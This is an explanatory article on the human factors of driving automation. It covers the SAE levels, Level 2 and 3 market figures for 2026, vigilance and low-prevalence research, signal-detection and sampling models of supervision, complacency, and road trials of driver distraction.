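# Human factors of automated driving: supervising, trust and seating

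## What is left for a person to do in an automated car?

Driving automation is the use of sensors and software to do part or all of the work of driving a car on public roads. As the car does more of that work, the person inside changes from a driver to a supervisor, then to a standby who takes over when the car signals, and finally to a passenger. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, examine whether people in these roles notice the car's mistakes, whether they trust it more than they should, how quickly they can take back control, and how they would like to sit once they no longer need to drive. Most automated cars on the road still depend on the person in some way, but what the person must do varies by system.

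### The parts of driving

The field takes its vocabulary from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. Engineers call the standard J3016, after its number. It divides driving into six subtasks that someone or something must perform from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users with lights, horn or gestures. The list excludes deciding where to go and when.

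For most purposes, the six tasks can be grouped into steering, speed control, and watching and responding. The standard adds the fallback, which is the job of taking over the driving or bringing the car to a safe stop when something breaks or the car reaches the end of the conditions it can handle. The fallback is treated separately from driving because a system may be able to do one and not the other. For example, a car that can handle a traffic jam may be unable to get off the road when its radar fails.

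Six levels, numbered 0 to 5, follow from asking who does each job while the system is on.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions | The person is a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Person | Person | Person | n/a | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Car does one, person the other | Person | Person | Limited | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Car | Person | Person | Limited | Supervisor |
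| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Person, when asked | Limited | Standby |
| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car | Limited | Passenger |
| 5, full automation | Car | Car | Car | Unlimited | Passenger |

"Limited" refers to a system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a system that works only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Level 3 and 4 systems must check that they are within their domain and must not operate outside it. A Level 2 system doesn't have to do this, so the driver has to know when a road is unsuitable. A Level 5 system would have no such limits, but none is on sale.

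The level of automation describes the feature in use, not the whole car. A car can be at Level 2 on the motorway, Level 4 while it parks itself, and Level 0 the rest of the time. Automatic emergency braking does not raise the level, because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's job. Conventional cruise control, which holds a set speed regardless of what is ahead, does not raise it either.

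### Supervisor, standby, passenger

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the person supervises. The supervisor watches the road at all times, remains responsible, and must notice and correct the car's mistakes. Level 2 systems need this supervision because, by definition, they recognise only some of what happens on a road. When a system overlooks something, it usually gives no warning because it has detected nothing to warn about. In such a silent failure, the person must detect the problem unaided.

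At Level 3, the person is a standby and may look away from the road. The car monitors the road and issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving, when it meets something it cannot handle or is about to leave its domain. SAE International calls this signal a "request to intervene" and the standby a "fallback-ready user". Its standard compares the standby to someone who notices a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. Even without a takeover request, the standby must react to obvious problems, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but not to a piece of mirror glass falling off.

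At Level 4, a passenger has no duties. If the system fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain, the car brings itself to a safe stop. It may prompt the person to drive on from there, but safety does not depend on whether they do.

### One motorway trip

A car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway covers about 31 metres a second. If a broken-down car standing in its lane beyond a bend comes into view 150 metres ahead, impact is just under five seconds away.

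When a car with a Level 2 system on rounds a bend towards a stopped car, the person must be watching the road, notice that the car ahead is not moving, and judge whether their own car will brake. Ordinary driving does not require that last judgment. The system may well handle the stopped car, and a supervisor who brakes whenever they are in doubt might as well drive. But a supervisor who waits to see what the system does will have less time to react if it does nothing.

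A person using a Level 3 system may be answering messages when a stopped car appears ahead. The system may brake in time by itself, or it may find the lane blocked and prompt the person to take over. Under SAE's definitions, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz system that became the first Level 3 product in 2021, gave ten seconds, according to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). In that time the person has to put the phone down, look at the road, work out what caused the alert, and steer or brake.

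At 110 km/h, a car travels just over 300 metres in ten seconds, so one that first detects an obstacle at 150 metres cannot give ten seconds' notice and has to handle the emergency alone. Drive Pilot ran only up to 95 km/h, a speed at which a car covers about 264 metres in ten seconds. If the system fails to detect the stopped car at all, it makes no takeover request, and a person at Level 3, who has no duty to be watching, has very little chance of catching the failure.

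With a Level 4 system on, the person may be asleep. If there is an obstacle ahead, the car goes round it or stops. In a similar example from SAE International, the motorway ends, a sleeping occupant misses the prompt to take over, and the car brings itself to a safe stop.

This is what people in each role should do, but what they actually do depends a good deal on how much they trust the system. Trust is the attitude that the system will do what they need in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behaviour of using the system and leaving tasks to it. The two often go together, but a tired driver may rely on a system they doubt, and a nervous driver may keep watching the road even though they trust the system.

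### What is on the road in late 2026

Supervising is by far the most common of the new roles. Berg Insight (2025), a market-research firm, put Level 2 at 28.1 per cent of new cars sold worldwide in 2024. Its figure for 2025, reported in Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates*, is 35.6 per cent. The IEA gives a much higher share for the same year, around half, up from less than 1 per cent a decade earlier.

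Different counting rules probably explain most of that gap. Berg Insight's own series suggests this, as its share of new cars at Level 1 or above falls from 68.6 per cent for 2024 to 55.6 per cent for 2025. New cars can hardly have lost that much equipment in a year, so the rise in Level 2 from 28 to 36 per cent is also uncertain. The figures support only a rough estimate of between a third and a half of new cars.

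National figures differ even more. Across the five largest European markets, the data firm JATO found Level 2 in 35 per cent of new cars in 2025, up from 22 per cent in 2022. Britain had the highest share, at 48 per cent. In China, an industry ministry official put the share at 70.5 per cent for the year to July 2026, and said that 34.2 per cent of new cars could follow a navigation route with the driver supervising (Tang, 2026, *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%*, Xinhua news agency).

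According to Berg Insight, roughly one in eleven new cars worldwide in 2025 had Level 2+, the industry's term for more capable Level 2 systems. In many countries these systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road.

JATO found that Level 3, which allows eyes-off driving, was close to zero in Europe in 2025. Supply there is shrinking. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, which both sold Level 3 systems in Germany, are leaving them out of their updated models, according to S&P Global. Level 3 is expanding in China, where authorities granted the first permits, for two models, in 2025. By July 2026, the first Level 3 cars were running on public roads in designated areas. Volkswagen also has a permit in China, but it covers testing in the city of Hefei and not sales (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

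American buyers are also waiting. General Motors will introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026). Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, but only within the areas where it runs its own taxis (Lambert, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, 2026). Buyers in late 2026 have very few cars to choose from that let them look away from the road.

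In some cities, people can travel purely as passengers in an automated car, but only if they hire it rather than own it. The IEA counted about 8,000 robotaxis in around 20 cities at the end of 2025, more than double the year before, most of them in China and the United States. Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American operator, had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). In California, it completed 1,528,823 rides that month with no one at the wheel, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

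The newest service is in Las Vegas, where Hyundai-backed Motional began carrying Uber customers without a driver on 2 December. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, also reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai, which runs driverless commercial services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, has 2,768 robotaxis. Baidu and WeRide are its main Chinese rivals.

Waymo passengers can still travel on city streets, but they cannot currently take the motorway trip described above. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways after some had entered closed lanes and construction zones. Walford reports that Waymo responded by suspending highway driving in all 15 of its American markets and recalling the software in more than 4,400 vehicles.

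### Engineering labels or instructions to drivers?

In SAE International's scheme, the manufacturer assigns a car's level of automation based on what the system is meant to do. Outside testing cannot establish the level, and a Level 4 car that enters a closed lane is still Level 4. The standard also defines people's roles by what they are meant to do. A driver who ignores the road is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep while on standby in a Level 3 car is still the fallback-ready user.

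This is reasonable as engineering, because a designer needs to fix what the system can rely on the person to do, and needs a category that doesn't change whenever that person falls asleep. The standard describes its levels as "technical rather than legal". *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report on the standard's first ten years, describes an effort that began with common technical terms and expanded over time to recognise the human roles.

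The objection is that people now read the level numbers as statements about duty. The IEA and S&P Global treat Level 3 as the point where liability passes from driver to manufacturer, although this is not in the standard. Regulators use the numbers too. NHTSA (2026), the American road-safety agency, uses Levels 3 to 5 to define which vehicles its reports to Congress on automated driving cover.

SAE's rules forbid fractional or qualified levels, yet the car industry routinely markets systems as "Level 2+" and even "Level 2++". The British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) warns that such labels can confuse people about what the car can do and what they must do. The driver has the same responsibility at Level 2+ as at Level 2, although the plus sign suggests that there is less to do.

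Professionals also confuse Levels 2 and 3. JATO describes Level 3 as "true hands-off driving", although hands-free systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise are at Level 2. The two levels differ in whether the person may look away from the road. Local law determines whether hands-free driving is allowed, and S&P Global notes that mainland China forbids it at both levels.

It is harder to show that the SAE level numbers themselves cause harm. The Department for Transport's review of 59 studies found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities with Level 2 systems and frequently overestimated what the cars could handle. But a buyer in a showroom is more likely to see a brand name than an SAE number, and the names may well be the larger problem. SAE advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for cars with no driver, cars whose driver is doing nothing,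 and cars that do any part of the driving.

Tesla renamed its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, in response to German objections to the name "Full Self-Driving" (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). The system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States, and the person behind the wheel has the same job under either name.

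## Why do people miss failures that are rare?

A driver using a Level 2 system has to catch mistakes that are rare and come without warning. Decades before any car on sale could steer itself, psychologists knew that people do this job badly, because radar operators, pilots and chemical plant staff were already doing it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem.

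In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, drew on other people's research into process plants and flight decks rather than running an experiment. She argued that engineers think of operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators have to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, and automating the rest of the work makes both jobs harder.

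Taking over is harder because skills fade. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. A once-experienced operator who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner again. Yet operators usually step in when something has gone wrong and the process needs more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but an operator who has to act in an emergency doesn't have that time.

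Engineers install automation because it can do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If it decides faster than a person can, and uses more information, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also warned that an automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" rather than silently.

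Loss of skill may be slight in cars, unlike in chemical plants, because a person who uses a Level 2 system on the motorway and drives the rest of the way still gets practice. The short time to respond is a bigger problem in the car. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

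### Half an hour of watching

Bainbridge based her view of monitoring on research that began in the Second World War. Allied aircrew searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights. They were well trained and motivated, but according to the National Academies' *Workload Transition*, they missed more and more of the blips that indicated submarines as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

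Mackworth built what he called the clock test, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one a second, and occasionally made a jump of double length. The watcher had to press a key after seeing a double jump. The test lasted two hours, with 12 double jumps at irregular intervals in each half-hour. People missed about 16 per cent of them in the first half-hour, then between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the other three. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

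Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This claim is stronger than Mackworth's results support, since his watchers still caught more than seven in ten jumps at the end of two hours. But they had a signal every two and a half minutes on average and nothing else to look at, while a driver may wait weeks for a Level 2 system to make a serious mistake. The road is more interesting than a blank dial, but much of what makes it interesting is unrelated to whether the system is working.

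Psychologists still disagree about what declines during a long watch. Watchers may become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or they may see it as well as before but become less willing to press the key. The same question comes up when the watch is short but the target is rare.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this in 2005 with a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People searched cluttered pictures for a tool and could look for as long as they liked. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

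People miss more items as the items become rarer. In a game where players screen luggage, 30 of the 78 illegal items studied appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these 27 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the source of those figures, reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, meaning that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The exact numbers may not apply to other tasks, because players of a game have little at stake and the items differed in more than their frequency.

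When targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). This suggests that they demand more evidence before answering "yes" and give up sooner when they see nothing. Some misses may be due to haste, since people can catch their own mistakes when they get a chance to correct their last answer. For moving displays, which are closer to what drivers see, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses to an earlier step: how strongly something has to stand out before it gets attention at all.

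General drowsiness does not fully explain why people miss rare failures. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment that kept the overall number of targets constant and changed which of two types was rarer. People missed more of whichever type was rare. False alarms did not change, which counts against the idea that people simply become less willing to answer "yes". If supervising a car works the same way, a driver who regularly corrects the system when it drifts at faded lane markings could still be poor at noticing when it fails to detect a stopped lorry.

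The effect is also hard to correct. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to slow down, and adding common targets to the rare ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer helped, and these also increased false alarms. The equivalent in a car would be a system that made mistakes on purpose to keep the driver alert. Bainbridge had already rejected that idea for industrial plants because operators would stop trusting the system.

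### Even an ideal observer misses rare failures

According to signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, even a perfectly rational observer would accept some of these misses. Suppose each event on the road gives a supervisor an impression, x, of how wrong things look. This impression varies around 0 when the car is working properly and around a higher value, d′ ("d-prime"), when it is failing, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. d′ is the observer's sensitivity. With d′ = 2, the two distributions overlap, so some failures look normal and some normal events look like failures.

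The supervisor needs a criterion, a value of x above which to step in. If p is the share of events that are failures, the best criterion is

x = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss].

The share of failures caught is then Φ(d′/2 − (ln β)/d′), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below x. The costs are relative to those of the correct response.

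If half of all events are failures and both kinds of error are equally serious, β is 1, the criterion is 1 and the observer catches Φ(1), or 84 per cent, of failures. If only one event in a hundred is a failure, β is 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the criterion rises to 3.3 and the observer catches Φ(−1.3), or about 10 per cent, of failures.

| Share of events that are failures | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Criterion | Failures caught | False alarms among normal events |
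|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The observer in the second row sees as well as the one in the first. Among 10,000 events, 100 of them failures, this observer misses about 90 failures and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of 95 errors. Keeping the old criterion would reduce the misses to 16 but produce about 1,570 false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, missing most failures is therefore the right choice.

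Misses and false alarms don't do equal harm in a car. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the two factors in β cancel out, and the criterion returns to 1. The supervisor again catches 84 per cent of failures but intervenes needlessly about 19 times for each one caught. Few drivers would keep using a system if they intervened that often, and needless braking on a motorway risks a collision from behind.

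People don't adjust fully to the stakes either. In the experiments reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for finding rare targets improved detection, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. A supervisor who knows that a miss could be fatal may still respond mainly to how rarely the car has failed.

Making failures easier to see helps more. With d′ = 4 and equal costs, the ideal observer catches about 80 per cent of failures that occur once in a hundred events, with fewer than one false alarm per thousand events. This supports Bainbridge's call for automation that fails obviously.

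### Complacency

The signal-detection example assumes that the supervisor looks at every event, but supervisors are often looking at something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation makes people check less well. Forty participants used a simple PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system gauges. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

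For some participants, the routine detected a constant 56 or 87.5 per cent of malfunctions. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught only around a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths in the group whose routine kept changing. When participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly everything, whether the routine's reliability was constant or changing.

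That last result matters a good deal for cars. People could see these failures, but missed them when they had other things to do. A Level 2 driver's official workload is light, but the driver can easily turn to a phone or a conversation. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey focused their 2010 review of this research on competition for attention. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

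The 1993 experiment is weaker evidence about rare failures than its reputation suggests. Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which would be intolerable in a car. Parasuraman and colleagues also emphasised the contrast between steady and changing reliability, so the experiment provides evidence that predictable automation makes people less vigilant, but less evidence about what happens as automation approaches perfection.

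In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection to the word "complacent". They argued that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance). The fault may lie in the design. Anyone with several things to watch must look away from each of them some of the time, and will miss anything that happens briefly while they are looking elsewhere. If a system rarely fails, the best strategy is to check it rarely. So to show that a person was complacent, an investigator has to show that they checked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure.

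Investigators have rarely met that standard. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75 per cent of the track worker accidents and near misses it examined, dating back to 2005. Aerossurance suggests the term may have been partly a convenient label.

### How often should a supervisor look?

To apply Moray and Inagaki's test, one needs to know how often a supervisor ought to look. Suppose a system fails at random, once every T seconds on average, and each failure does damage at a rate of h per second until the supervisor notices. Each look costs c, in effort or in time taken from something else. If the supervisor looks every t seconds, a failure goes unnoticed for t/2 seconds on average. The total cost per second is

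c/t + ht/(2T).

The first term is the cost of looking, and the second is the cost of failures that nobody has noticed yet. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

t = √(2cT/h).

The best interval between looks therefore grows with the square root of the time between failures. If the effort of a look scores 1 and the harm from an unnoticed failure scores 2 per second, a supervisor should look every 10 seconds at a system that fails every 100 seconds. If the system improves so that it fails every 10,000 seconds, or about once in three hours, they should look every 100 seconds. Failures now last 50 seconds on average before anyone notices, up from 5. The supervisor would seem to have become careless to an investigator looking at one of those failures, but the combined score for effort and harm per second has fallen by nine-tenths.

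In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out the best pattern of looking in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. Unlike in the formula above, the best pattern in this simulation was the same whether or not the automation was reliable. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation looked less efficiently than others. But their looking became more efficient with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. This partly supports Moray and Inagaki, since the participants were checking badly for some reason other than gradually growing overconfidence.

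People don't reliably find the best interval between looks. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes a prediction task in which participants chose when to pay for a new sample. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways. So a supervisor who seldom looks may or may not be behaving rationally.

The square-root rule also depends on damage that builds up steadily, as it might when a chemical process drifts slightly off its target. In a car heading for a stopped vehicle, an unnoticed failure costs nothing until the last moment at which the driver can brake, and then it may cost a life. Call the time available for noticing w and the loss from a crash L. A supervisor who looks every t seconds, with t longer than w, catches a share w/t of the failures. The cost per second is

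c/t + (L/T)(1 − w/t), which is the same as L/T + (c − Lw/T)/t.

The best choice is now either to check at intervals of w or not to check at all. If Lw/T is greater than c, shortening the interval keeps helping until t equals w, when the supervisor catches every failure they could recognise. If Lw/T is less than c, checking is never worth the effort. Greater reliability therefore does not change the best interval until the system is so reliable that the supervisor may as well stop checking.

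In the earlier example, a driver travelling at 110 km/h sees a stopped car come into view 150 metres ahead. Hard braking takes roughly 60 metres, which leaves about three seconds before the driver must brake. If they need one second to react, they have two in which to notice the car. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a crash is ten million times as bad as the effort of one look. Then looking up every two seconds is worthwhile unless such failures are more than 20 million seconds apart. That is about 5,600 hours, or more than a decade of driving for most people. If the crash were worse, this threshold would rise in proportion.

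The objection is right about what an investigator can infer from a single miss, and it can justify long gaps between checks in a plant where faults develop slowly, but not on a motorway. A driver could look away for longer on an empty, straight road with a clear view, but would have to know in advance that nothing was about to appear. The driver's task resembles Mackworth's clock test, but with a far rarer signal. The calculation mostly shows how unreasonable it is to ask someone to look up every two seconds, for years, in case of something that may never happen.

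Drivers' own experience also misleads them. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a hypothetical car that makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time, so that the driver must grab the wheel or crash on one day in a hundred. At 99 per cent, the driver would have to step in daily and would stay alert. At 99.99 per cent, the car feels safe for months at a time. After three months without a failure, a sensible person would correctly conclude that failures are rare, but couldn't tell whether they are rare enough to make watching unnecessary.

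### Out of the loop

A supervisor can have their eyes on the road and still be slow to act because they have not been following what is happening. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, after the control loop in which a person acts, sees the result and acts again. The person loses situation awareness, which is noticing what is around them, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next.

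Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose routes in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions from stored rules. The researchers compared five levels of control, from working unaided to leaving every decision to the program. Then the program failed and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had been using full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the other participants, but understood less of what those facts meant. People who had kept a larger part in the decisions were less affected.

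Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. People making a decision have to work out what the information implies, while people watching a program decide can take in the same information without using it. If so, telling drivers to watch the road will solve only part of the problem. However, the experiment measured slower decisions in a route-choosing task and did not test whether people could brake within two seconds.

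Which part of the work is automated also matters. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared ten ways of dividing a dynamic control task between a person and a computer. Having the computer carry out actions helped performance most while the system worked, but people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well when it failed. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness and lower workload. Level 2 systems carry out the steering and braking, and leave the person to keep up with events without acting on them.

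### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people lose touch with work that a machine does for them, the most capable automation should leave them least prepared when it fails. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, from those that only display information, to those that analyse it, to those that recommend an action, to those that carry the action out.

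In a meta-analysis, more automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload, but it also lowered situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do. Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The meta-analysis summarised results largely by whether they were statistically significant, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

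Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that findings from laboratory tasks would hold for professionals doing complicated work. They put licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, varied the degree of automation and did not find the trade-off. In a reply published in 2020, Wickens, Onnasch, Angelia Sebok and Manzey objected that the experiment had used unsuitable automation, had not measured routine performance and had assessed situation awareness badly. They added that the experiment might have been too small to detect the trade-off, and that the operators' own ratings did show signs of it.

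The reply gives good reasons not to treat the nuclear study as a refutation, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence from real control rooms. The dispute matters less for cars. Reactor operators work in crews, hold licences for the plant they run and practise for emergencies. Most people who buy a Level 2 car have none of that, so in this respect they are much more like the participants in the laboratory experiments. A Level 2 system is also past the point at which Onnasch and colleagues found the most harm, because it both chooses how to steer and brake and carries out those choices.

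## What do drivers do when the car steers and brakes for them?

Laboratory research on rare failures suggests that people using a Level 2 system will watch the road less carefully than people driving manually. On real roads they do look away more than when driving manually, and some also eat, groom themselves or handle a phone more. The size of the change varies widely between groups of drivers, and it does not reliably come with lower mental effort. It does not necessarily cause more crashes, since the car may also prevent some that a distracted driver would otherwise have had.

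### Measuring attention

Researchers can't observe attention directly, so they rely on indirect signs of it. Cameras show how much of the time a driver looks away from the road and how long each glance lasts. One of these can change without the other. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe a road study in which ten drivers spent no more time looking away with a Level 2 system on, but took longer glances at the touchscreen. A hazard can appear and develop during a long glance. Under NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices, a task is distracting if single glances exceed two seconds and the total exceeds 12 seconds.

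Researchers also count secondary tasks, meaning anything a person does besides driving. Visual-manual tasks, such as texting, use the eyes and hands. A third measure is time with both hands off the wheel, but this alone is a poor guide to attention, since a driver can watch the road with folded arms.

Mental workload is the effort a task takes. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, heart rate or brain activity, or with a detection response task, in which the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. A slow response usually means driving is taking most of the person's attention. But Biondi has argued that people also respond slowly when they have too little to do, so a slow response may instead mean that the driver is drowsy.

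### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one of the more detailed road trials. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 Boston-area drivers who each used a Volvo S90 as their own car for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. The car's Pilot Assist system combined adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with lane centring. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel.

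Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers divided the drivers into groups A, B and C according to the version they used. Analysts coded the drivers' behaviour from video. The final data covered 139 hours on motorways and similar roads, at speeds above 40 km/h. The table shows the percentage of driving time that each group spent on visual-manual tasks, and the hours of Pilot Assist use on which the figures are based.

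| Group | Weeks | Driving manually | Using Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted later. From the beginning, group C was distracted for about a third of its time with Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, group B's distraction with the system on was nearly all eating, grooming and similar activities, while group C mostly used phones or the car's controls. Group A's time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent, but group B almost never let go.

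These percentages are less certain than they look. Group B's 24.7 per cent comes from 0.6 hours of driving, or about nine minutes of distraction among ten people, and a few long spells of eating could account for much of it. Group A's later difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was not statistically significant for visual-manual tasks as a whole, although the increase in hands-off driving was. Group C provides by far the most data, but its difference was significant only in the first two weeks.

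### Weeks or hours?

The IIHS team had earlier explained group A's change as complacency that grows as drivers come to trust the system. Group C fits that explanation less well. In the journal version of the trial, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may lead drivers to disengage sooner. Group C drove more than twice as many motorway hours as either of the other groups. But it also had newer software, and its training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the training for groups A and B emphasised its limits. The trial cannot separate these causes.

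Hours of use may matter more than weeks. In the first two weeks, the analysed driving included about two hours of Pilot Assist per person in group C, but only ten minutes in group A and 14 minutes in group B. If groups A and B really changed after so little use, group C could have changed in the same way on its first few trips, and a two-week average would not show it.

Easy roads also leave drivers with attention to spare. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) reports a trial by University of Utah researchers with 30 drivers new to Level 2 systems. Each driver did a detection response task while driving two stretches of highway, commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the test. At first, drivers responded more slowly with the system on than when driving manually, which the researchers took as a sign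 of higher workload. After practice, workload with the system on had fallen on the easier highway but, according to the Department for Transport, stayed high on the harder one, which was curved and mountainous.

Drivers in the Utah trial used the system more than 70 per cent of the time. As the weeks passed, they triggered more warnings and reported feeling more comfortable about not watching the system closely. They also did more secondary tasks, but this increase did not depend on whether the automation was on. The researchers suggested that people may have become more comfortable multitasking in an unfamiliar car. The Volvo trial shows signs of this too, since groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually.

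Distraction can rise in two other ways without anyone becoming complacent. Cautious drivers may try the system and stop using it, so the later data come from people who are relaxed about using it. Drivers also decide when to switch it on, and someone may turn on Pilot Assist because they want to eat a sandwich, rather than eat because it is on.

Comparisons between new and experienced users have a similar weakness. In a long naturalistic study that the Department for Transport describes, drivers with Level 2 experience were nearly twice as likely to do secondary tasks with the system on as when driving manually, while less experienced drivers tended to do fewer. This fits with drivers adapting over months, but the two groups were different people.

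### Simulators and real roads

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Each study compared Level 2 driving with manual driving. To put different measures on one scale, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Samples | Change with Level 2 on | 95% interval |
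|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from driving | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Secondary tasks, all studies | 10 | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Secondary tasks, simulators | 3 | +0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
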